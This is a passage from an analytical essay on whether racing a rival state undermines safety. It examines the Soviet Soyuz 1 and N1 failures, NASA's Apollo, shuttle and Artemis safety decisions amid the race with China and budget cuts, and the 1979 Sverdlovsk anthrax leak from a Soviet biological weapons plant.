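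The evidence for the race argument is stronger for Soyuz 1 than for Apollo 1. Siddiqi calls the flight a gamble, motivated above all by the American lead. Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, and Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the space programme for the Communist Party, both applied pressure. They also had domestic reasons to want a spectacle, since May Day was a week away and the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution fell that year. Mishin's 1990 testimony is mixed. He said his people never worked "without being hurried", but also that no supervisor would have approved the flight without being sure of his own system.

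### The 203 faults

A popular story, which IFLScience's *The Man Who Fell From Space* calls heavily disputed, says that Gagarin and senior technicians inspected Soyuz 1, found 203 structural faults and listed them in a ten-page memo that officials suppressed. IFLScience traces the number to *Starman*, a biography of Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony. If the story were true, it would be the clearest case in the space race of leaders rejecting a written safety warning.

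The book first came out in 1998, and the story spread widely in 2011, when Robert Krulwich of the American broadcaster NPR wrote about a new edition. Its account of the memo rests on Venyamin Russayev, a former KGB officer who said he had been Gagarin's friend. The space historian Robert Pearlman told Live Science that nobody had verified Russayev's story or knew how reliable he was (*New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors*). Krulwich came to suspect that Russayev had never been interviewed for the book.

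Other parts of the book's account are wrong. In the book, Komarov weeps with rage as he falls, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, says goodbye to him by video phone. Pearlman wrote in SpaceNews that the flight transcripts show a calm pilot and no such call. The book also has Gagarin demanding a spacesuit on launch day, but Soyuz crews did not wear them until after 1971. Siddiqi sent Krulwich a list of corrections, which Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov, who died crashing to Earth* reprints. The list does not address the memo, so it remains unconfirmed but not disproved.

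A better-documented count comes from a different spacecraft, the first Soyuz. Testing in the summer of 1966 found 2,123 problems, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Building early Soyuz*, and about 35% of them, more than 700, required hardware changes. A count of 203 faults in a Soyuz the next spring is therefore quite believable. But this doesn't show that Gagarin wrote the list or that anyone hid it. The case against the flight doesn't depend on the list, because everyone who approved the fourth flight knew that the three test flights before it had failed.

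### The rocket nobody fired on the ground

To reach the Moon, the Soviets were also building the N1, a rocket comparable in size to NASA's Saturn V. Its first stage had 30 engines that had to be fired and steered together, compared with five larger ones on the Saturn V. If each engine had a 99% chance of working, all five would work 95% of the time, but all 30 only 74% of the time. The N1's designers meant it to survive losing a few engines, but this meant it also depended on the control system that shut them down.

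NASA built test stands big enough to fire whole stages. Each Saturn V engine ran at least three times before it flew, the last time as part of its stage, according to Chertok, who worked under Korolev and Mishin. Korolev decided not to build a stand for the N1's first stage. His deputy Leonid Voskresensky argued with him about it until Korolev threatened to beat him with a stick, and Voskresensky resigned in 1964. The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972. It failed each time before the first stage had finished burning, and the second failure destroyed a launch pad less than three weeks before the American moon landing.

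Air & Space Magazine attributes the decision not to test the stage to a lack of money and time. RussianSpaceWeb says the stage was too big to test, but this may be much the same reason, since NASA paid for a stand large enough to test a stage of similar size. Time was short because the programme had started late. Money was short largely because the Soviet armed forces, which controlled much of the budget, wanted missiles for the arms race with the United States. In 1965 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told fellow officers, "We cannot afford to, and will not, build super powerful launch vehicles."

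Chertok summed up the ground tests with the old saying that if you buy cheaply, you pay dearly. He was a senior figure in an organisation that had lost the race, so he had reasons to blame the budget. But four failures in the one stage that nobody had test-fired as a complete unit on the ground are hard to attribute to bad luck.

### What the fire changed, and who landed first

After the fire, NASA reviewed the entire Apollo programme and its management, and rebuilt the spacecraft. The new hatch opened outwards within seconds. Engineers replaced most of the flammable material and protected the wiring. On the pad, the cabin now held 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen, and the crew switched to pure oxygen at low pressure only after launch. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which had up to nine members, no more than four of them from NASA. The panel was a step towards independent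 oversight, although it could only advise.

The first Apollo crew flew on 11 October 1968, about 20 months after Grissom's crew had been due to fly. That delay was four times as long as the one Holmes had wanted $427 million to avoid. The cost of the rebuilding is harder to separate from NASA's other spending. Total spending fell from $5.4 billion in 1967 to $4.7 billion in 1968, so Congress did not raise the total to pay for the rebuilding, and NASA must have found the money within a shrinking budget.

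The Moon landing slipped by less than the full 20 months because work on the rest of the programme continued. The Saturn V first flew, without a crew, in November 1967. Webb had told Kennedy to expect a landing in late 1967 or early 1968. It came in July 1969, about a year and a half late, and some of that delay would have happened without the fire. NASA could absorb the delay because it had avoided promising the public any date earlier than the end of the decade.

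The United States stopped to make its spacecraft safer and still won the race, while the Soviet Union skipped tests and never landed anyone on the Moon. This is evidence against the claim that safety work loses races, but two facts weaken that evidence. First, the Soviets had to stop as well. After Komarov's death, their next crewed flight was on 26 October 1968, 15 days after the first Apollo crew launched. NASA's pause set it back so little partly because its rival had its own accident three months after the Apollo 1 fire. Second, the Americans had started earlier, with a larger budget and one agency in charge, while Soviet designers fought over competing rockets, and a leader with those advantages can stop for a long time and still win.

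The race to fly people around the Moon was much closer than the race to land them there. In late 1968 two uncrewed Soviet spacecraft, Zond 5 and Zond 6, circled the Moon but had serious failures on their way back. Soviet managers cancelled a flight with two cosmonauts planned for early December. Apollo 8 orbited the Moon that Christmas, and Kamanin wrote in his diary of "lost opportunities". Caution lost the Soviet Union at least this stage of the race, but the cosmonauts might have died on the way home if they had flown.

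Apollo 8 was also a risk. NASA added it to the schedule only in August 1968 and put a crew on a Saturn V for the first time, even though the rocket had lost two engines on its previous flight. Reports that the Soviets were about to send men round the Moon were part of the reason. NASA was still willing to take risks to win the race after the Apollo 1 fire, but unlike before the fire, it had a spacecraft it had taken apart and tested, and a rocket whose stages had all been fired on the ground.

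### Safety staff after the race

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noticed after many hours of hearings that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited the safety staff to the meeting about the O-rings the night before the launch.

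NASA had few safety staff left. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent 10%, which together is about a third of one full-time job. The New York Times reported in May 1986 that NASA had cut its reliability and quality staff by 71% since 1970, while the agency as a whole shrank by about a third. At the Marshall centre in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters, the safety staff was shrinking while the number of flights rose. The head of that safety staff reported to the director in charge of developing the hardware.

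The missing staff might have caught the problem. Only one of the first nine shuttle flights had shown damage to the O-rings in these joints. More than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, did. Nobody had put the figures together, and the head of quality at Marshall told the commission that once someone did, "the data just jumps off the page". A crew safety panel, which had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, had ceased to exist by 1981. The advisory panel that Congress had created after the Apollo fire was still at work, but it had never looked at the joint.

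The commission attributed the cuts to a belief that the shuttle, declared "operational" in 1982, needed less checking now that its flights were routine. It contrasted this with NASA's "extensive and redundant" safety programme during and after the Moon landings. NASA had more people checking its work when it was racing the Soviet Union than when it was not. The race had paid for them, and when the money went, they were easier to cut than the engineers who built the hardware. Safety staff were cut severely without the pressure of a rival state, and the earlier rivalry may even have prevented such a cut.

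NASA still faced other kinds of pressure. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) blamed NASA's attempt to reach 24 flights a year and demands from Congress and the White House for internationally competitive launch prices. It found that NASA had put schedules and costs ahead of flight safety. NASA was competing for customers, not against the Soviet Union. A large safety staff also guarantees little by itself. Apollo had one in January 1967, yet nobody classed the Apollo 1 test as hazardous.

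In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth, again with seven people on board. Over the previous decade the shuttle programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power. Some of the money went to cost overruns on the International Space Station, which the United States was by then building with Russia.

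## The return to the Moon and the race with China

Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. The United States and China both plan to send people there soon, and China has promised to do it by 2030. The American programme, Artemis, uses NASA's Space Launch System rocket and the Orion crew capsule. Two companies, SpaceX and Blue Origin, are building the landers.

On 3 September 2025, Jim Bridenstine, who ran NASA for most of President Trump's first term, told a Senate committee it was "highly unlikely that we will land on the Moon before China". His main worry was SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship rocket. The lander has to refuel in space from a series of other Starships, which nobody had ever tried. The committee's chairman, Senator Cruz, said the country was "in a new space race with China", according to The Space Review's *Go faster, somehow* (2025). Another witness, the former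 NASA official Mike Gold, predicted that a Chinese landing would bring a "global realignment" affecting the American economy and national security.

Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary and acting head of NASA, told NASA staff at a town hall the next day that the testimony had made him angry. He promised that NASA would beat China to the Moon, and do so safely, fast and right. According to the fullest account, SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Duffy* (2025), he then agreed that safety should guide NASA's work, but warned that "sometimes we can let safety be the enemy of making progress". He said there was always a balance, but NASA had to "take some leaps" and could not do nothing because it was "afraid of any risk".

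This statement by the person in charge of NASA is close to the race argument, but Duffy did not name any test, inspection or safety post that NASA should give up. He also left within months. Jared Isaacman, a billionaire who had led private space flights, took over in December 2025 and made most of the decisions that followed.

Duffy was also defending a White House proposal, made in 2025, to cut NASA's budget by 24%, from $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion. He thought this was enough for the Moon, because exploration would get more money while the rest of the agency got less, and he promised to ask for more if it wasn't. NASA's leaders were therefore promising to win a race with a smaller budget, whereas the race in the 1960s had brought the agency much more money.

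### The Orion heat shield

Artemis had a safety problem that predated Duffy. A capsule returning from the Moon hits the atmosphere at nearly 35 times the speed of sound, and Orion's heat shield has to withstand about 2,800°C. The shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and slowly wears away. On Orion's first flight to the Moon, an uncrewed mission in 2022, pieces of char broke off in more than 100 places, leaving some holes more than an inch deep. These counts come from a press report reposted on *Raumfahrt*, a German page of space news.

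NASA announced in December 2024 that the Avcoat was not porous enough, so gas built up inside it until the charred layer cracked and came away. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, more porous parts of the same shield did not lose char in the same way, which supports this explanation.

The next flight, Artemis II, was to carry four astronauts around the Moon with a heat shield of the same design. NASA gave several reasons for thinking this was safe. Data from the first flight showed that a crew would have survived. Engineers had reproduced the char loss on the ground with arc jets, which blast samples with very hot gas. They had also changed Orion's path through the atmosphere. NASA did not send another empty capsule through re-entry first.

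The weak point was that NASA relied on improved ground tests, when earlier ground tests had failed to predict the problem. The Space Review reports that Amit Kshatriya, then a senior Artemis manager, blamed "a lot of little links in the error chain".

In 1967, the Soviet Union put a man on Soyuz 1 about two months after a test capsule came back with a hole in its heat shield. NASA took more than three years to fly a crew on Orion after the capsule's heat shield was damaged on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. At the start of 2024, it still planned to fly the crewed mission, Artemis II, that year, but it delayed the flight because of several problems with Orion, including the heat shield. NASA therefore accepted a long delay for safety while China was working on its own Moon landing.

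Artemis II took off on 1 April 2026 and landed in the Pacific on 10 April. NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost much less char than on Artemis I, in fewer and smaller pieces, as the ground tests had predicted. A former NASA director of mission operations said it had lost char in about nine places. In October, after a fuller analysis, NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. The match with the ground tests is better evidence that the shield is sound than the safe landing is, since a poor shield can survive one flight by luck.

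The mission had other troubles. The astronaut Victor Glover recalled that a warning of a suspected cabin leak came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn (Dobrijevic, 2026, *'Cabin leak suspected'*). Engineers also had to investigate a fault in the line that vents urine into space.

Artemis II was the last flight for this heat shield design, according to Space.com's *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*. NASA had deferred the permanent repair to later capsules and used a gentler re-entry plan for the existing one. The American nuclear laboratories had faced the same choice with their old bombs, but NASA did far more testing before it decided and needed the old design for only one more flight.

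### A test flight before the landing

Until February 2026 NASA planned to land astronauts on the next mission, Artemis III. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, published its annual report on 25 February. The report concluded that the mission as planned "cannot be accomplished with appropriate margins of safety". The panel objected to a "stacking of firsts": the first operational use of the lander, the first refuelling in space, new spacesuits, the first docking between Orion and the lander in lunar orbit, and the first landing at the Moon's south pole.

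Even if each new step is quite safe, the risks add up, as they did with the 30 engines of the Soviet N1 rocket. The danger also depends on where a step fails. If docking fails in Earth orbit, the crew can go home the same day, but a crew that cannot leave the Moon has no way back.

The panel was especially doubtful about Starship. It thought having the lander ready within the next few years was "probably not achievable", according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III* (2026). Starship is 52 metres tall, about six times its width, and the panel considered the physics of landing it on rough, badly lit ground "questionable at best".

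Two days after the report came out, NASA changed the plan. Artemis III will now stay in low Earth orbit, where four astronauts will test systems needed for later landings (NASA, 2026). They will practise meeting and docking with test versions of both landers. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) puts the launch in mid-2027. The landing moves to Artemis IV in 2028. Isaacman suggested that the timing was a coincidence, and said in NASA's announcement of the report that the agency was "already on the path to implementing change". The new plan is close to what the panel had recommended.

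When NASA hired SpaceX in 2021, it aimed to land on the Moon in 2024. The target had slipped to 2028 before NASA added a test flight to the plan, and it is still 2028.

In October 2026 the panel praised the new Artemis III and said it would soon ask NASA to rethink Artemis IV as well. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports the concerns of Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut. He had heard that fuelling one lander would take 22 launches. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that it would take six to eight. Precourt also noted that NASA requires only one uncrewed landing. The lander must restart its engine afterwards, but it doesn't have to take off and return to lunar orbit, so the astronauts could be the first to attempt the take-off they need to get home.

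SpaceX plans to transfer fuel in orbit in early 2027 and to attempt the uncrewed landing late that year. NASA will have about a year to learn from these tests if both go perfectly, and less if either fails.

Isaacman wants to land before China does and before Trump leaves office in January 2029. The second deadline is tighter. If China needs until 2030, NASA could spend most of another year on its tests and still land first. NASA's planners have to allow for China landing earlier, but rivalry with China does not fully explain why the landing has to happen in 2028.

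On 23 October, NASA said it would not choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers until tests showed which was the obvious choice, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). NASA has a second lander as a backup partly because of the race with China. It feared that Starship's delays would let China win, so it reopened the landing contract in 2025, giving Blue Origin a reason to speed up.

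### Who left NASA, and why

NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22% of its total. GAO's *NASA* (2026) attributes this to the administration's order to shrink the federal workforce. The agency froze hiring and offered staff incentives to resign or retire early, so the losses depended largely on who chose to leave. Of NASA's 36 major projects, 25 reported to GAO that the losses had affected them.

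NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA's Plan to Land on the Moon* reports that the Orion programme lost 10% of its civil servants and struggled to fill key positions, and that the Space Launch System lost 20%. It also reports that a mission to study the atmosphere of Venus lost so many managers and engineers that it cancelled some of its work on reducing risks, though it has since tried to rebuild its staff.

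These figures suggest that competition with China did not drive the cuts. NASA's moon rocket programme lost a fifth of its staff, nearly as large a share as the agency as a whole. An agency cutting staff to win a race to the Moon would be unlikely to let so many of the rocket's staff leave.

In July 2025, 363 scientists and current and former NASA employees signed the Voyager Declaration, addressed to Duffy, which warned that the rapid changes could "compromise human safety", according to Gizmodo's *Nearly 4000 NASA Employees Quit as Part of Trump Buyouts*. A former astronaut who visited the agency that year wrote in The Space Review that the fear and uncertainty among staff seemed "a serious safety concern". Frightened engineers are less likely to report problems. NASA responded that safety "remains a top priority", according to CBS News' *More than 20% of NASA's workforce requests to leave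 agency*.

The clearest cut to safety was on the International Space Station. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the advisory panel's finding that the station had been "pushed to the brink of safe operations by significant budget cuts". The station now has fewer supply flights, spare parts and staff. A broken component or a late cargo ship, which NASA could once have handled easily, might now force American astronauts to come home early.

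Saving money was also a large part of why NASA chose Starship, the lander that worries the panel so much, in 2021. SpaceX's price was far lower than those of its two competitors, and its technical scores were as good or better. NASA uses fixed-price "service" contracts of this kind to save money, but the panel says they have made it harder for the agency to supervise the safety of spacecraft still in development.

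Isaacman has started to reverse some of the staff losses. In February 2026 he announced that NASA would hire again, and he plans to hire some contractors as civil servants. But the experience of the staff who left is harder to replace than their number, and the White House has again asked for a smaller budget.

### Winning the race on a smaller budget

Congress largely ignored the proposed cut for 2026 and gave NASA $24.4 billion, but by then thousands of people had already decided to leave the agency. For 2027 the White House again asked for $18.8 billion. The House appropriations committee recommended $24.4 billion in May. The Senate's bill, released in November, would provide $24.9 billion (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

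| | NASA total ($ billion) | Artemis ($ billion) | Everything else ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, approved by Congress | 24.4 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| 2027, White House request | 18.8 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| 2027, Senate bill | 24.9 | 8.3 | 16.6 |

If the three Artemis figures cover the same things, the White House would raise spending on the Moon by 9% and cut the rest of NASA by 38%. The race with China may harm safety indirectly through this shift. It helps explain which parts of NASA would shrink, though not why the White House wants a smaller agency. The space station is in the last column. At the 2025 town hall, Kshatriya, by then NASA's top civil servant, told staff to stop doing anything that did not help NASA reach the Moon or beyond, though he added that people in supporting roles were helping too.

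The senators used the same rivalry to argue for more money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary by its Republican members, justifies NASA's funding partly as ensuring that the country "wins the race against China to the Moon". The summary lists no separate sum for safety, but a full budget pays for engineers and spare parts. The senators who appeal to the race are therefore also protecting NASA's safety spending from people who want to save money.

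The White House has also used the race to ask for safety equipment. On 23 November it asked Congress for another $2 billion to keep Artemis on schedule. *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (Smith, 2026) quotes a list that includes spacesuits, thrusters, habitats and "safety systems for astronauts". The money would come in a stopgap spending law to replace the one that expires on 11 December. As of late November, Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills for 2027 and had not decided whether to pass another stopgap.

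China was not the stated reason for any of the cuts to NASA's staff or to the space station, and the wish to save money explains them much better. Competition with China has put more pressure on the schedule. A fixed landing date limits how many tests NASA can do, even if it has the money for more.

### How much risk to accept

Duffy did not develop his point about safety and progress, but there is a serious case for it. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each launch of the rocket and Orion costs about $4 billion. Repeating the uncrewed flight to check the heat shield would have used about half of a year's Artemis budget and delayed the programme further. Judging by Artemis II, the repeat flight would have revealed little wrong with the shield. Money spent on one very unlikely danger is not available for other safety needs, such as spare parts for the station.

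Long gaps between flights create risks of their own, because teams forget what they knew and new staff have no flights to practise on. Astronauts also choose to go, and they understand the risks better than almost anybody, unlike the villagers who drank from the Techa River or the farmers near Hanford.

The safety panel accepts more risk than one might expect. Before Artemis II, it expressed "confidence in NASA's disciplined handling of known technical risks" and did not ask NASA to wait for a perfect heat shield. It also wants NASA to fly regularly, and it welcomed a test flight in Earth orbit that adds another crewed launch. It objects to NASA taking many poorly understood risks at once to meet a deadline.

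Astronauts can consent only to dangers that someone has found and told them about. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule, with a crew on board, lost five thrusters near the space station and, for a time, some of its ability to steer. NASA did not declare a mishap, which the panel said had left staff unsure who was responsible for the risk and had made it harder to learn from the flight. Under Isaacman, NASA has since classified the incident as a "Type A" mishap and published an investigation.

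Precourt and the panel's chair, Susan Helms, have both flown in space, so they accept that some risks are worth taking. But they can only advise. If NASA keeps its current plan for Artemis IV, the first crew to use the lander will depend on a take-off that nobody has required SpaceX or Blue Origin to demonstrate.

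## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, and killed at least 66 people. Nobody could publish doubts about the compound's safety, as NASA's safety panel can about a Moon mission, because the Soviet Union was making biological weapons there in violation of a treaty it had signed, and denied it.

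The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It allows defensive work, such as research on vaccines, but set up no inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in November 1969.

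### Why the programme grew

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the Soviet decision to expand the programme to between 1969 and 1971, before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Most of the expansion came after the signing. In 1973 the government founded Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian drug agency that developed weapons for the army. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed more than 60,000 people, according to Alibek and Handelman (1999) in *Biohazard*. Ken Alibek had been Biopreparat's deputy chief before he moved to the United States in 1992.

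In the late 1960s the army reportedly considered closing the programme. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary, and Soviet biology was weak because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who had influence with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up with Western research on genes. He reportedly wrote to the party leadership in 1970 or 1971 that national defence depended on this research. According to one story, which Zilinskas says may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His ally General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing weapons programme and wanted to save it.

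Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could argue that the Americans would use the new genetics to make deadlier germs. Alibek writes that even a sceptical general had to agree it was "dangerous, if not outrageous, to be behind the West in anything". The two men were using the rivalry with the United States to get money for research, and neither seems to have said anything about safety.

### Belief in a secret American programme

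Zilinskas and his colleague Milton Leitenberg interviewed ordinary weapons scientists from the Soviet programme. The KGB had told all of them in briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some had found the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings, which were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

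Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew that the United States had stopped developing biological weapons, but they may have been less sure. According to the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff, a Soviet general secretly working for the Americans had passed Moscow false reports of American biological work.

The evidence that this belief drove production targets is weak. In 2016 the documents on the offensive programme were still secret. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes some Kremlin papers that have been released, but these show leaders near the end of the Cold War debating how to hide the programme. Most of the scientists who have talked worked for Biopreparat and had no clearance for high-level decisions. Zilinskas points out that the larger, military part of the programme, which included the Sverdlovsk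 compound, has stayed closed.

The programme also had other motives. Many of the scientists thought the weapons were meant for China. The army had staffed the Sverdlovsk compound since 1949, before the United States said it had closed its own biological programme. Alibek also says that in 1988 officers asked him about loading anthrax onto the SS-18, a long-range missile. He calculated that ten warheads needed at least 400 kilograms, which the plants could make in 10 to 14 days. He based the amount on the size of the missile, not on American stocks.

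### How investigators traced the spores

Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. In 1980 the state news agency reported a natural outbreak among farm animals, and in 1986 the health ministry said the source was bone meal made from infected cattle, according to Chas (2022). In 1988 Soviet doctors brought photographs and figures to the United States. They reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed every death to eating infected meat.

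The meat explanation was believable. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to review its evidence, called it "completely plausible". *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) shows that American intelligence never accepted the explanation.

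Russian pathologists had kept notes and tissue from the autopsies, and by early 1993 they had published evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores (Meselson, 1993, *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*). Meselson also took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government was using to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews. They removed three people whose tissue did not show anthrax and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 dead. They also found 11 survivors (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). Other accounts, such as Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, keep the figure of 68.

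The team then worked out where the patients had been during the day in the first week of April. It knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, living and dead. It placed 60 of them in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, that ran south from the military biological facility, Compound 19, to the edge of the city.

The cases of five army reservists, together with weather records, date the leak to Monday 2 April. The reservists lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes at the base next to Compound 19. The classes began at 8.30 that Monday, and the men went home each evening. The first recorded illness was on 4 April. Between those dates, data from the city's airport show the wind blowing along the strip only on 2 April, from early morning until evening. It rarely blew that way again that month.

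Sheep and cattle died farther along the same line as the human cases, in six villages to the south-east. The most distant village, Abramovo, was 50 kilometres from the compound, and its first two sheep died on 5 April. Contaminated meat is very unlikely to have killed people and animals in a straight line downwind of a laboratory.

A Russian official objected that a leak from the compound should have killed far more people nearby than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it travels, so it reaches more people even as it thins. In their model, the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and three kilometres, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of four.

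General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the Russian defence ministry still denied the leak in 1998. He said nobody at the base had fallen ill and the compound had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. But five people on the government's own list of the dead had lived in Compound 19.

The size of the leak is still disputed. It matters because a vaccine laboratory could lose a gram of spores, but hardly several kilograms. Meselson and colleagues estimated the release from deaths at a pipe workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2% of the workers died. They first assumed that a dose of 8,000 spores kills half of those who inhale it and that people vary greatly in vulnerability. Nine spores each would then be enough to kill 2% of the workers, and the compound would have needed to release only about four billion spores, or a few milligrams. If everyone is equally vulnerable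 and the average lethal dose is higher, the release was 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

American weapons experts thought this estimate absurdly low and insisted that pounds had escaped. The dispute over the amount does not affect where or when the leak happened, and a small leak would not rule out a large factory. There is better evidence than the size of the leak that Compound 19 was a factory. Zilinskas says its main job was mass-producing germs for weapons. Boris Yeltsin, the local party chief in 1979 and later Russia's president, said in 1992 that the defence minister had received orders to scrap its "production facilities".

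### Alibek's missing filter

Alibek's account of the cause is the most widely repeated. He says that Compound 19 worked in three shifts, drying anthrax and grinding it into powder, and that only the filters on the exhaust pipes kept the dust from reaching the city. A technician removed a clogged filter and left a note, but the shift supervisor, Nikolai Chernyshov, did not copy it into the logbook. The next shift found nothing unusual in the log and started the machines, which blew spores out of the building for several hours until a worker noticed that the filter was missing.

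Alibek was not there and heard the story from people who had worked at the plant and from officers who had directed the clean-up. In 1984 a colleague introduced Chernyshov to him as "the guy who killed all those people". Chernyshov's hands shook and he left the room without a word. Their meeting suggests that people inside the programme believed the story, and perhaps that Chernyshov did too, but he never told it himself.

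Several details do not fit the 1994 study:

| | Alibek and Handelman | Meselson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time of release | Night of Friday 30 March | Daytime on Monday 2 April |
| Deaths | 105, according to a scientist at the plant | 66 |
| Ceramics factory nearby | Nearly all the night shift died within a week | 1 to 2% of daytime workers fell ill |
| Cause of late cases | Street cleaning stirred up spores | Slow incubation, up to 43 days |

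Alibek suspected that the KGB had changed the dates in the medical records. But the KGB could hardly have changed the diary notes that one reservist's family showed the team, and the reservists were not at the base on 30 March. The study is more reliable on all four points. Alibek also says everybody was in a hurry to get home because it was a Friday, and that explanation fails if the leak happened on a Monday. His errors don't disprove his account of the missing filter, since people often remember what went wrong better than when it happened.

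Later writers have added little independent support for the filter story. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* presents it as fact, but the details match Alibek's, including a toll of about 105, so the paper probably repeats his testimony. Zilinskas, who had many more interviews to draw on, mentions only an accident at a production facility. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, in an extract on AbeBooks, calls the filter "one account" and says exactly what happened is still unknown. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak but never explained how, as Dawn notes.

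The case that production pressure contributed to the leak is weaker still. Three shifts and short maintenance breaks would make mistakes more likely, but only Alibek describes them. His statement that pressure to produce more was "increasing by the month" refers to the period after the accident. He also says that money was never a problem, and replacing a filter costs very little. Nobody has reported a Soviet official refusing a safety measure at the compound because the Americans were ahead.

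Some evidence suggests that the army's plants had less protection than Biopreparat's. In 1981 General Vladimir Lebedinsky, Smirnov's successor, saw the sealed enclosures at a Biopreparat plant and joked that his own installations did without them. A party official replied that such enclosures might have prevented the Sverdlovsk leak. Alibek is again the only source, and he worked for Biopreparat, the army's competitor.

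The choice of site was a clearer failure. In 1937 a Soviet researcher unknowingly caught plague at his institute, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died, and the government moved the institute to an island in a lake some 350 kilometres away. Yet twelve years later the army was staffing its new germ plant inside a large city. By 1979 about 5,000 people lived in Compound 19 and 10,000 in the base next door.

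### What secrecy cost

Secrecy probably caused some of the deaths. If Alibek is right, senior officers at the compound knew about the leak within hours and told neither the city nor Moscow. Alibek, who trained as a doctor, also says that penicillin can stop inhaled anthrax if the patient takes it before the first symptoms. Symptoms in this outbreak most often began nine or ten days after exposure, and a warning on 3 April would have reached the hospitals before anyone is known to have fallen ill. Instead, doctors had to identify the disease themselves and did not confirm it until 11 April. At least 14 people had died by 10 April, according to the case list compiled by Meselson and colleagues.

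The cover story then misdirected part of the response. Inspectors burned meat at roadblocks, police shot stray dogs, and posters warned people about uninspected food. Alibek says the authorities jailed market traders for selling bad meat. Doctors still helped by giving antibiotics to patients' households, and from mid-April clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. But they did not know that the people most at risk were those who had been in a strip downwind of Compound 19 on 2 April, so they could not reach them first.

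There was no independent oversight. Smirnov, whose directorate ran the plant, led the official delegation that flew in after the accident. The deputy health minister, Pyotr Burgasov, came with him. Burgasov had once been a deputy head of the country's biological defence programme, and he later presented the meat story in America. Alibek heard from a military official that Yeltsin went to the compound and demanded entry, but the defence minister had ordered the guards to keep him out. If so, even the most powerful civilian in the region could not inspect the plant. The villagers below Mayak had not known what their plant was releasing either, but by 1979 the Soviet Union had another reason for secrecy, because it was violating a treaty.

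The government made no public safety reforms because it denied that there was a fault to correct. Alibek says there was no thorough investigation inside the programme either, because it would have raised awkward questions among officials who did not know the weapons existed. Chernyshov went unpunished and was later sent to work at Alibek's plant. Nobody in authority told Alibek about Chernyshov's part in the accident. About a year after the leak, a 250-litre container of dried anthrax fell open on its way to a bunker at Compound 19. The officer in charge closed it, ordered disinfectant and did not tell his superiors.

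### The move to Stepnogorsk

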